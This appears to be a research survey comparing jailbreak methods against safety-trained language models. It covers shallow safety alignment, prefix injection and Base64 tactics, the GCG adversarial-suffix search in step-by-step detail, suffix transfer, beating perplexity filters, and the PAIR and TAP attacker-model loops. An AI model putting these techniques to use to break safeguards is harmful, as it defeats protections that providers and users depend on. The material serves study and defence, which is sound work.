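# Gradient-based jailbreaks compared with attacks by humans and by language models

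## Safety training and three ways of attacking it

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. Users of ChatGPT began to share jailbreaks soon after its release in 2022, most of them in ordinary English. Researchers then added two automatic methods. One searches numerically over strings of text until it finds one, often unreadable, that makes the model comply. The other uses a second language model to write prompts, read the replies and revise the prompts. The US standards agency NIST (2025) similarly divides jailbreak techniques into optimization-based attacks, manual attacks and automated attacks by a model.

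A numerical search may test a quarter of a million strings, most of them meaningless, while a person may send twenty messages and have a reason for each. Comparing these methods is a way to find out whether many attempts or well-chosen ones break safety training more reliably.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the conversation so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

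p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At zero, it always picks the most likely token. At the settings most people use, the same prompt can produce different replies.

Developers first train a chat model to predict the next token across a very large body of text (pretraining), and then to follow instructions. In safety training, they collect harmful requests together with refusals and adjust the network's weights to make the refusals more probable, either outright or relative to a harmful answer to the same request. This procedure does not give the model a fixed rule to follow. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) argue in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* that it makes harmful output less probable but does not remove the model's ability to produce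 it.

Repeating a harmful request can be enough to get past a model's safety training. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023. A language model acting as judge counted no successes with one response per request, but with 100 responses per request, at an ordinary temperature of 0.8, it counted at least one success for half of the requests. Llama 2 is old and some of the responses were incoherent, so the figure is no guide to current models. But any model that samples its tokens may respond differently to the same request, so a single refusal doesn't show that it will always refuse.

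In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi and colleagues (2024) compared Llama and Gemma models before and after safety training and found that the two versions differed mostly in their first few output tokens. They called this shallow safety alignment. They also found that even a model without safety training gives fewer harmful answers if someone writes the opening words of a refusal for it.

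*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why the later tokens of a refusal contribute little to safety training. Once a response has opened with an apology and a refusal, even a model with no safety training will usually carry on refusing, because that is how such texts continue. Training changes the weights most where the model's predictions are poor, and here they are already good. The paper proves that if the model without safety training gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at that position is at most a constant times √(2ε), which approaches zero as ε shrinks. (A gradient measures how much, and in which direction, a small change in one quantity would change another.) The theorem describes an idealised case. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the measured probabilities were far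 below 1, though they rose sharply after the first few tokens.

They rose for harmful answers as well as for refusals, which helps an attacker. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful phrase into the middle of a long refusal and found that the model could then give a harmful answer. Someone who controls only the prompt cannot edit the reply this way, but they can look for a prompt that makes an agreeable opening more probable, as many optimization-based attacks do.

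### Two explanations from 2023

The best-known account of why safety training fails is *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which predates most of the attacks it is now used to explain. It proposed two causes and used them to design new attacks.

They called one cause "competing objectives". A chat model is trained to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. In a tactic they call prefix injection, the user asks the model to begin its reply with a particular harmless-looking opening. Declining to write it would go against the model's instruction training, and a refusal straight after it would be improbable text. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of 32 test requests under this tactic, but only 6% when the researchers replaced the opening with a neutral greeting.

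The other cause is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in an encoding or a rare language in which it has never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues wrote requests in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, and asked for encoded replies. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests, while the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for 3% and mostly could not understand the input. The researchers concluded that scale alone would remove neither cause.

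Attacks that combined tactics worked best, with one combination succeeding on 94% of the requests to GPT-4. For each of the 32 requests, at least one attack worked on GPT-4 and at least one worked on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Claude resisted role-play almost completely, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but other attacks still worked.

Those models are obsolete, and the percentages are now only of historical interest. The explanations are still in use, although *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats them as a hypothesis and describes the specific reasons for failure as insufficiently understood. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the internals of GPT-4 or Claude, so their evidence was indirect. Shida and colleagues later found support for mismatched generalization in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, where a single tactic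 succeeded in one of seven categories of harm and a combination succeeded in five. Seven categories is a small sample, and the result would be the same if the extra tasks had merely distracted the model from judging the request, which the same paper gives as another explanation.

Both causes can also apply to attacks that use unreadable strings. Such a string is probably very different from anything in the safety training data. If the search that produced it aimed to make the model begin its response agreeably, the string also exploits the model's tendency to continue text plausibly.

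### What the attacker can see, and whom the attack harms

An attacker with white-box access can read the target model's weights and compute gradients through them. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, which sometimes include token probabilities. Gradient search needs white-box access, while people and attacker models can work from text alone. However, a string found by a search on an open model sometimes works on a closed one too. Someone attacking a model on their own hardware can make as many attempts as they can pay to compute, whereas the provider of a hosted model can limit queries or ban the account.

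In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or tunes the attack against a particular defence instead of replaying a fixed list of old jailbreaks. That defence may include more than safety training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers increasingly add input and output filters to safety-trained models, and models have become harder to break, but attackers still succeed at a high rate.

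Prompt injection resembles jailbreaking, and the same studies often cover both. In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, whereas in a prompt injection, as this report uses the term, a third party plants text in an email, web page or other material that the model reads, and the text makes the model act against its user's wishes. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and attributes it to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel.

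Prompt injection results are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, because the two kinds of attack target different safeguards. An injected instruction may ask for something harmless in itself, such as adding a person to a chat channel, which safety training gives the model no reason to refuse. The model fails by treating a stranger's instruction as the user's. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that success rates for prompt injection were falling, but this does not mean refusals had become more robust. Injection experiments can still show how well different attackers find inputs that steer a model. They matter to the comparison because some of the main evidence on human attackers comes from injection contests.

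### What an attack success rate counts

Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate. In the common version, which Nguyen and colleagues write out, there are n forbidden requests, the attacker gets up to K responses to each, and a judge labels every response a success or a failure:

attack success rate = (number of requests with at least one successful response) ÷ n

The rate is thus a share of requests, not attempts, and a larger K can raise it without any improvement in the attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example involving gradient search. An earlier study reported a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat for a method called Generation Exploitation, against 31% for a gradient attack. Generation Exploitation sampled 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while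 the gradient attack got one response per request. If each response has a 1% chance of success, 392 of them contain at least one success 98% of the time, so the 89% and 31% rates do not show which method is better.

The choice of judge affects the measured success rate as much as K does. Nguyen and colleagues measured a 96.0% success rate for attacks that translate requests into rarely used languages when they counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when a language model checked whether the response was specific and convincing. In one set of 50 responses, 31 only translated the request back into English. Gradient attacks may be especially prone to inflated scores. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that unreadable strings can make a target model ramble, which some judges wrongly count as compliance.

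### The loop that the attacks share

The attacks share a basic structure. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), who broke twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe it as a loop of four steps: propose candidate inputs, score them, select the best, and update whatever produces the next candidates.

| Step | Gradient search | Attacker-model search | Human red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
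| Propose | Gradients point to promising token swaps in the current string | A language model writes a new prompt, with past attempts and feedback in view | A person writes or edits a prompt |
| Score | A program computes how probable the wanted reply has become | A judge, usually another model, rates the target's reply | The person reads the reply, or an automatic judge rates it |
| Select | The program keeps the best-scoring swap | The program keeps high-scoring prompts | The person keeps whatever looks promising |
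| Update | The new string replaces the old one | The program feeds the results back to the attacker model or retrains it on them | The person revises their strategy |

The standard gradient attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds a short string called an adversarial suffix after the request and changes it one token at a time. In the best-known attack by a language model, PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), an attacker model rewrites its prompt after seeing each reply.

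*Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks that keep rewriting one prompt from attacks that exploit the history of a dialogue. Dialogue complicates the scheme a little because earlier turns stay in the target's context. Each proposal therefore changes the conditions for the next, and the natural candidate to score is a whole conversation.

### Volume and targeted intelligence

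Volume is the amount of search an attack uses, measured in queries, candidates or computation. Targeted intelligence is the use of understanding, feedback and reasoning to decide what to try, and it shows in the quality of each candidate. The question is which of the two elicits more forbidden behaviours from a safety-trained model, and which does so more reliably when the model or the defence changes.

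If every attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attacker can raise K by making more attempts, or raise p by choosing them more intelligently. When K·p is small, the chance is roughly K·p, so making ten times as many attempts helps about as much as making each attempt ten times as likely to succeed. Real attacks depart from this formula because an attacker who learns from each reply changes p, and because p differs between requests. Where p is zero, repetition doesn't help, and the attacker has to try something else.

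Every attack combines some volume with some intelligence. In its published form, GCG tries 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to find a suffix of 20 tokens, but it uses the gradient to narrow down which swaps to try. Nguyen and colleagues ran PAIR with at most nine responses from the target, but each also involved writing and judging by other models. The two counts are not directly comparable, because GCG scores a candidate from the probability of a wanted reply, without having the target write a full answer. A contest with hundreds of human entrants also produces a great many attempts. The families of attack differ in their proportion of volume to intelligence, and a comparison between them rarely changes only one of the two.

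The simplest attack is to repeat the same request, which relies on volume alone. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and put each one, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a high temperature. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the earlier study had reached 88%, under a somewhat different judge. The researchers point out that many of the 160 requests were hardly harmful to begin with, and the model had complied with 31% of them on the first attempt. Even so, they recommend that anyone who reports the best of many attempts for a new jailbreak first show that it beats repeating the original request.

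## Searching for adversarial suffixes with gradients

Most gradient-based jailbreaks derive from greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG starts with a meaningless filler suffix, usually 20 tokens long, and searches for a better one. Gradients had long worked well against image classifiers, because an attacker can change a pixel's value by a tiny amount. In text, an attacker has to replace whole tokens, and earlier automatic searches had mostly failed against safety-trained chat models.

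### One step of GCG

To compare suffixes, the attacker needs a number that falls as a suffix gets better. GCG uses this loss:

L(s) = −log p(t | r, s)

Here r is the request, s is the suffix and t is the target opening, an agreeable first sentence that restates the request. A loss of 4 means the model would write exactly this opening with probability e⁻⁴, or 1.8%. A loss of 0.1 corresponds to about 90%.

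Zou and colleagues searched for a suffix that would make the model begin its reply with a chosen opening. They targeted only the opening because a harmful request has many possible answers, and an attacker can't know in advance which wording the model is most likely to produce. They expected that once a model had begun agreeably, it would usually go on to answer. They made the opening restate the request because a suffix could make a single agreeable word probable just by changing the subject to something harmless.

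Each step of the search has four parts. The numbers below are the standard settings, for a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

1. The software represents each suffix token as a one-hot vector, a list of 32,000 entries that are all 0 except for a 1 at the token in use. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to these vectors, which gives 32,000 numbers for each of the 20 positions.
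2. At each position, it shortlists the 256 tokens with the most negative gradient. These are the tokens that seem most likely to lower the loss.
3. It draws 512 candidates. For each one, it picks a position at random and a token at random from that position's shortlist, and changes only that token.
4. It runs the model on all 512 candidates, computes the exact loss of each and makes the one with the lowest loss the new suffix.

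A "coordinate" is one position in the suffix, and the search is "greedy" because it takes the best candidate in the batch without looking ahead. It takes that candidate even if it is worse than the current suffix, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

The last part would be unnecessary if the gradient were exact. Suppose that token a now stands at some position and that g is the gradient there. The estimated loss after a swap from a to b is

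L(s) + g[b] − g[a]

The gradient's estimate of how replacing token a with token b changes the loss would be correct if the loss changed in a straight line as the vector moved from a to b. But a gradient only describes very small moves, and a swap is a large one, in which the entry for a drops from 1 to 0 and the entry for b rises from 0 to 1. The points in between do not correspond to any text. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to cut 640,000 possible single-token swaps to a shortlist of 5,120, then computes the exact loss for about a tenth of those. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) argues that the error in the gradient's estimate makes the search fail against heavily defended models.

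A toy example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose that the suffix has three positions, the vocabulary has ten words and the current loss is 4.0. There are 27 possible single swaps. With two shortlisted words per position, six remain, and the search might draw these four:

| Swap | Loss estimated from the gradient | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1 to "river" | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| Position 1 to "seven" | 3.0 | 3.7 |
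| Position 2 to "lamp" | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Position 3 to "green" | 3.4 | 2.9 |

"River" has the best estimate but would make the suffix worse. GCG picks "green", which has the worst estimate of the four but raises the probability of the target opening from 1.8% to 5.5%. The algorithm then computes a new gradient, because the best word for position 1 may depend on the word in position 3.

This dependence can also trap the search. Suppose changing positions 1 and 2 together would lower the loss to 0.5, but changing either one alone would raise it to 5. A search that changes one token at a time and always takes the best candidate will probably never make both changes.

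### The size and cost of the search

A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can take 32,000²⁰ forms, or about 10⁹⁰. A standard run of 500 steps tests 256,000 of them, or about 2 in every 10⁸⁵. Testing that many at random could succeed only if working suffixes were very common. GCG can find rarer ones because the loss also measures partial progress, so the search can build on suffixes that don't yet work.

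In *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2024) found that GCG took about 510 steps and 76 minutes per request against Llama 2 7B on one data-centre GPU. Almost all of that time goes into re-scoring candidate suffixes.

It is uncertain how much the gradient contributes. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) ran GCG with replacement tokens drawn at random instead of from the gradient's shortlist, and changed nothing else. In prompt injection attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the random version succeeded in about 33% of attempts and the standard one in about 25%. The comparison covered one model and half of their test tasks, so it doesn't show that random proposals are better, but the gradient evidently didn't help much there. The random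 version still re-scores its candidates exactly. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) confirmed with a baseline that random suffixes without any search are much weaker. Most of GCG's guidance may therefore come from testing many candidates and keeping the best.

How a search distributes its candidates across positions can greatly affect its success. At each step, AutoPrompt, an earlier method, picks one position before testing any replacements and tests them only there. Zou and colleagues compared it with GCG, using the same number of candidates per step, by trying to make Vicuna-7B, an open model trained on ChatGPT conversations, write exact harmful strings. AutoPrompt succeeded for 25% of the strings and GCG for 88%.

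### The results of 2023

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on AdvBench, a benchmark they wrote that includes 500 harmful requests. When they searched for a separate suffix for each of 100 requests, GCG succeeded on 99% of them with Vicuna-7B and 56% with Llama 2 7B Chat.

The search can also look for universal suffixes, which work on many requests. It adds up the losses and gradients for 25 requests, bringing in a new request only once the suffix works on the earlier ones. On 100 requests that the search had not used, a single universal suffix succeeded on 98% with Vicuna and 84% with Llama 2. Suffixes made for one request each succeeded on only 56% with Llama 2. Working suffixes probably existed for many of the requests on which these individual searches failed, so the searches must often have got stuck.

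The result that drew most attention was transfer, in which a suffix made on one model works on another. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on Vicuna and on Guanaco, another open chat model, and tried them on closed models with 388 new requests:

| Closed model | Request alone | One suffix | Best of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
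| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

In the last column, a request counts as a successful attack if any of the four suffixes worked, and PaLM 2 also got eight chances to respond to each prompt. Zou and colleagues suggested that the OpenAI models were easier targets because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's output.

One of the researchers also took the requests that GPT-3.5 still refused with the suffix attached and reworded the plain English part by hand, spending at most 30 seconds on each. Nearly all of the reworded requests worked. The suffix had weakened the model's refusals enough that a person could overcome them in very few attempts.

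### Doubts about transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested transfer more widely in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They repeated the 2023 procedure, made three suffixes on each set of source models, and tried the suffixes on 13 open models. They measured how much each suffix raised the success rate over the requests alone, using a classifier to judge success instead of searching for refusal phrases. On Gemma-7B, Llama 2 7B Chat and one version of Starling-7B, the average gain was zero. Suffixes made on Llama 2 7B did not reliably work on Llama 2 13B, or the other way round.

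The pattern depended on how developers had trained the models. Llama 2, Gemma and Starling had gone through preference training, in which a model learns to favour better responses over worse ones. Models such as Vicuna, which had only learned to imitate example responses, were much easier to break. Preference-trained models were hard to attack even with suffixes made on the same model. On Llama 2 13B, such suffixes raised the success rate by only 4 percentage points on average.

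These results don't contradict the 2023 experiments. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little to GPT-4, and they did not rule out transferable suffixes. In the journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), they softened "not universal" to "not consistently transferable".

Li and colleagues found even less transfer to the closed models. They used the same 388 requests and listed the same versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but their Vicuna suffixes succeeded on only 10% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 4% to GPT-4. Zou and colleagues had reported about 34% for both models with suffixes from Vicuna alone. Stricter judging may explain part of the gap, since Li and colleagues checked responses with a keyword list, then with a language model, then by hand. OpenAI may also have changed the filters around its models in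 the meantime.

Huang, Shah and colleagues are more optimistic about the attacker's chances in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*. An earlier version, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, reports that a GCG suffix can be universal and transferable even if the search used one model and one request. This is compatible with the findings of Meade and colleagues if good suffixes exist but most runs miss them. An attacker who makes hundreds of suffixes and keeps the best may see strong transfer even when an average over three suffixes shows none.

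It is still hard to predict which suffixes will transfer. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 10,000 suffixes per model and found that similarity in meaning between prompts was only a weak predictor. The target seems to matter more than the source. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) took GCG strings made on each of five open models of about seven billion parameters and tried them on the other four. The transferred strings succeeded on 52% to 73% of requests to Vicuna, but on no more than 1% of requests to Llama 2.

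### Larger and newer models

Researchers report mixed results from attacking newer open models directly. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on three models and had GPT-4o judge the responses. GCG succeeded on 62.6% of AdvBench requests with Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% with Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% with gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model that writes out its thinking before it answers. On requests for harmful code, the rate for gpt-oss-20b rose to 12.3%.

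Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to attack. However, the three models come from different developers and had different safety training, so size may not explain the difference. Each search also covered only 20,000 candidates, less than a tenth of the standard number.

Turbal and colleagues gave GCG one hour per request. It succeeded on 69% of 48 requests with Qwen-2.5-7B and 77% with Mistral-7B. It never succeeded with Llama-3-8B, and its 4% success rate with Llama-3-70B was no higher than that of the same requests without a suffix. The larger Llama model is almost nine times the size of the smaller one, but they resisted about equally well, which suggests that safety training matters more than size. The researchers stored the weights at low precision to save memory, which may have weakened the attack, since GCG succeeded 25% of the time on the full-precision Llama-3-8B.

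The evidence on closed models comes from testing suffixes developed on open ones. Hofer and colleagues took prompt injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on larger models. Suffixes made for a single task succeeded in 61% of attempts on the original model, 25% on Qwen3-32B, 24% on Qwen3-235B and 22% on the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B. Size and reasoning seem to have made little difference among the larger Qwen models. The suffixes succeeded in less than 2% of attempts on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash was slightly more vulnerable, at 7.7% for universal suffixes. These attacks were prompt injections rather than jailbreaks, but the results give no sign that an attacker can now break leading closed models with suffixes from a small open one.

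### Improvements to the search

Researchers have published many variants of GCG, and AI agents have lately begun to write them too. Some make better use of the gradient. Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, average the gradient over successive steps, so that one misleading gradient has less influence:

g ← μ·g + (1 − μ)·(new gradient)

Adding momentum (μ = 0.6) to a 20-step search raised the average success rate of universal suffixes on Vicuna from 38.1% to 48.6%. For suffixes made for a single request, the gain was only one percentage point. Momentum also made little difference in longer searches. In Li and colleagues' tests of up to 1,000 steps on Llama 2, plain GCG reached 54% and the momentum version 56%.

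GCG randomly picks which positions to change, but Li and colleagues noticed that the best swaps usually replaced a token whose own gradient was positive. This is probably because, in the formula for the estimated loss, a positive g[a] means that removing a should lower the loss. Their method, MAGIC, changes only tokens with positive gradients, several at a time. On Llama 2, it raised the success rate to 74% and cut the average time from 76 minutes to 50.

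A better starting point helped even more. An earlier method called I-GCG starts each search from a suffix that has already worked on an easier request, and uses a target opening that promises a harmful answer more explicitly. Li and colleagues tested both ideas on Llama 2, separately and together:

| Target opening | Starting suffix | GCG | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Filler | 54% in 510 steps | 74% in 334 steps |
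| Explicitly harmful | Filler | 82% in 955 steps | 64% in 474 steps |
| Standard | Reused | 68% in 64 steps | 100% in 40 steps |
| Explicitly harmful | Reused | 80% in 158 steps | 100% in 23 steps |

The explicit target raised GCG's success rate but nearly doubled the number of steps, and it made MAGIC's results worse unless the search also had a good starting point. Reusing a suffix from an earlier attack cut the number of steps for GCG by a factor of eight. Someone had to find that suffix first, but an attacker can reuse it for any number of requests.

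The added tokens can also go before the request or on both sides of it. Eddoubi and colleagues adapted GCG to put them before the request. This raised the success rate from 45% to 60% on Qwen2.5-7B but lowered it from 94% to 71% on Mistral-7B, so neither position is best in general. They also tried each finished string in both places and counted a success if either worked. For strings optimized as prefixes, this raised the success rate on Vicuna from 83% to 99%, though part of the gain may come from having a second attempt. Hofer and colleagues split 30 tokens between the two sides of an injected instruction. On one set of tasks, about 14% of attempts succeeded, compared with 8% when all the tokens came before the instruction and 3% when they all came after it.

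Another way to improve the attack is to reduce the computation in each step. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* replaces the exact gradient with a prediction from the model's internal activations, which avoids the backward pass. Where the attack worked at all, this gave 2 to 2.4 times as many successes per unit of time.

### Unreadable text and perplexity filters

GCG suffixes usually look like random fragments of words, code and punctuation, which makes them easy to detect. A common measure is perplexity. For a text of n tokens, a language model computes

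perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 50 means that the tokens were about as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. A GCG suffix has a much higher perplexity than ordinary prose, so a provider can reject any prompt whose perplexity is above some threshold.

Turbal and colleagues set the threshold at the 90th percentile of ordinary user prompts. GCG's success rate fell from 69% to zero on Qwen-2.5-7B and from 77% to zero on Mistral-7B. The filter stopped none of the successful attacks by methods that write readable text, including PAIR. But this threshold also rejects one in ten ordinary prompts, which few providers would accept, and a looser filter lets more attacks through. Zhang and Wei used an existing filter with its default settings on Vicuna, and it lowered the success rate of the best GCG suffixes from 73% to 28%. For suffixes found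 with momentum, the rate fell only from 86% to 76%, apparently because those suffixes happened to be less strange.

An attacker who expects a perplexity filter can include perplexity in the loss. Turbal and colleagues do this in a method called greedy coordinate diffusion. A diffusion language model, which can fill in gaps anywhere in a text, proposes candidate tokens that fit their surroundings. The search then re-scores the candidates much as GCG does, with an added penalty for high perplexity. The method needs the target's token probabilities but no gradients. It succeeded on 85% of requests with Llama-3-8B and 71% with Llama-3-70B, and the filter did not lower either figure.

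The comparison with GCG slightly favors the new method, which collected at least eight promising prompts per request and had a language model choose among them. GCG followed its original procedure, and the low-precision weights hurt its performance. Even so, the gap on the Llama models is large. The experiment also shows that a perplexity filter cannot stop a search designed to get past it.

### Low loss without a harmful answer

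The loss only measures the probability of the response's opening. A model can write that opening and then refuse, change the subject or produce nonsense. When Tan and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5-0.5B, 93.3% of responses contained no stock refusal phrase, but GPT-4o judged only 62.6% to be harmful. On Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 68.7% and 39.9%.

They also tried a variant of GCG that sometimes accepts a slightly worse candidate to avoid getting stuck. At its best setting, it raised the keyword score on Llama-3.2-1B to 73.6%, but GPT-4o's scores showed no clear improvement.

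A prompt can produce the target opening and still lead to an evasive answer, so greedy coordinate diffusion also checks answers during the search. Once it finds a prompt that produces the opening, the target model generates up to 512 tokens and another model rates the result. If the answer turns evasive, the search lowers the probability of the token where the evasion began. This takes more computation per candidate, but it rewards harmful answers instead of agreeable openings.

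Keeping only the suffix with the lowest loss can also discard successful ones. In *GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM* (2026), the share of prefix attacks that produced a working prompt at some point was 11 percentage points higher than the share that ended with one. When Zou and colleagues transferred suffixes to closed models, success rose during the first half of a run and then declined, although the loss on the source models kept falling. The later steps seem to overfit the suffix to the source models. Stopping earlier or testing suffixes from several points in the run helps in such cases.

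The average loss of a universal suffix can fall because the suffix gets better on requests where it already works, while it still fails on the hard ones. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, therefore give more weight to the requests with the highest loss. They also run many short searches and continue only the promising ones, instead of using all the compute on one long search. They report higher success rates in less time with several variants of GCG.

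In *TACS*, Xiao (2026) tracked loss and success rate over 500 steps on Llama-3-8B. After about step 350, plain GCG's loss kept falling but its success rate hardly changed. Xiao kept GCG's way of proposing candidate suffixes and changed the rule for choosing among them. The new rule gives more weight to the first tokens of the target opening, where refusals tend to return, and favours candidates that the next step can probably still improve. With the same number of steps and candidates, the universal suffix from plain GCG succeeded on 20.5% of 200 requests, compared with 61.5% for one from an earlier method with a less restrictive target and 96.0% for one from the new rule.

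The plain search used 128 candidates per step, fewer than usual, which may have lowered its success rate. But with the same number of candidates, a better way of choosing among them more than quadrupled that rate. The gain did not carry over well to GPT-4, a stronger model not used in the search, where the success rate rose only from 2.8% to 10.5%.

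## Attacks written by a language model

Unlike a gradient search, an attacker model can work through an ordinary chat interface, write prompts in plain English, and use each refusal to revise the prompt. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, the best-known method of this kind.

### How PAIR works

PAIR uses three models: an attacker, a target and a judge. A single run, which the researchers call a stream, goes as follows.

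1. The attacker model receives a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions. It states the forbidden request, explains the task and gives examples of possible attacks, with reasons why they might work.
2. The attacker model writes a short assessment of how to improve on its earlier attempts, then a candidate prompt.
3. The target replies to the candidate. It has no memory of earlier candidates.
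4. The judge reads the prompt and the reply and labels the attempt a success or a failure.
5. After a success, the stream stops and returns the prompt. After a failure, the software adds the prompt, the reply and the score to the attacker's conversation, and the attacker model writes a revised prompt.

GCG gets one number for each candidate, its loss. PAIR's judge returns only a yes or no, but the attacker model can also read the target's reply. The reply may show that the target objected to the topic, or that it cooperated but gave a harmless answer, and these problems need different revisions.

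Chao and colleagues wrote three versions of PAIR's system prompt, based on role-play, appeals to logic and appeals to authority. They ran 30 streams per request with at most three rounds each, so the target saw no more than 90 prompts. They chose many short streams because most successes came in the first or second round. Results got worse in streams of more than 50 rounds because the attacker model started to repeat itself.

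The examples in the system prompt also seem to matter more than the attacker's written reasoning. Against Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 93% of requests with its full instructions, 87% without the assessment step and 76% without the examples. The drop to 87% may be noise, since the same setup that scored 93% here scored 88% elsewhere in the paper.

### Twenty queries against a quarter of a million

The main test used 100 requests from a benchmark called JailbreakBench. The attacker was Mixtral, an open model, and the judge was Llama Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe text. GCG had its standard budget of 256,000 candidates per request.

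| Target | PAIR success rate | PAIR queries per success | GCG success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 | 56% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 4% | 56.0 | 2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | needs weights |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | needs weights |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | needs weights |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | needs weights |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | none | needs weights |

These models are long obsolete, but the difference in scale is still instructive. On Vicuna, PAIR needed about 25,000 times fewer queries than GCG but was only about 190 times faster (34 seconds per success against 1.8 hours), because GCG doesn't wait for a full reply to each candidate. The times are not strictly comparable, since PAIR called models on other companies' hardware and GCG ran on a single GPU. PAIR's query counts also leave out failed requests, which could use all 90 queries.

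PAIR's prompts transferred to GPT-4 better than GCG's. Of the prompts that had worked on Vicuna, 27% of PAIR's also worked on GPT-4, compared with 4% of GCG's. On GPT-3.5 the two were about equal, at 52% and 57%. Chao and colleagues suggest that readable prompts exploit weaknesses that models share because their training data are similar.

### Branching and pruning

PAIR's streams share no information, so a stream with a promising start gets the same three rounds as a hopeless one. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) changed this in *Tree of Attacks*. Their method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), repeats four steps:

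1. The attacker model writes four variations of every prompt that is still in play (branching).
2. An evaluator model discards variations that no longer ask for the original information, before the target sees them (pruning).
3. The target replies to the rest, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search.
4. If no reply scores 10, the software keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts and begins another round, up to a limit of ten rounds.

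A round therefore sends the target at most 40 prompts, and the search spends them on variations of whatever has come closest so far. Mehrotra and colleagues compared TAP and PAIR on 50 requests from AdvBench, with Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator for both:

| Target | TAP success rate | TAP mean queries | PAIR success rate | PAIR mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
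| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |

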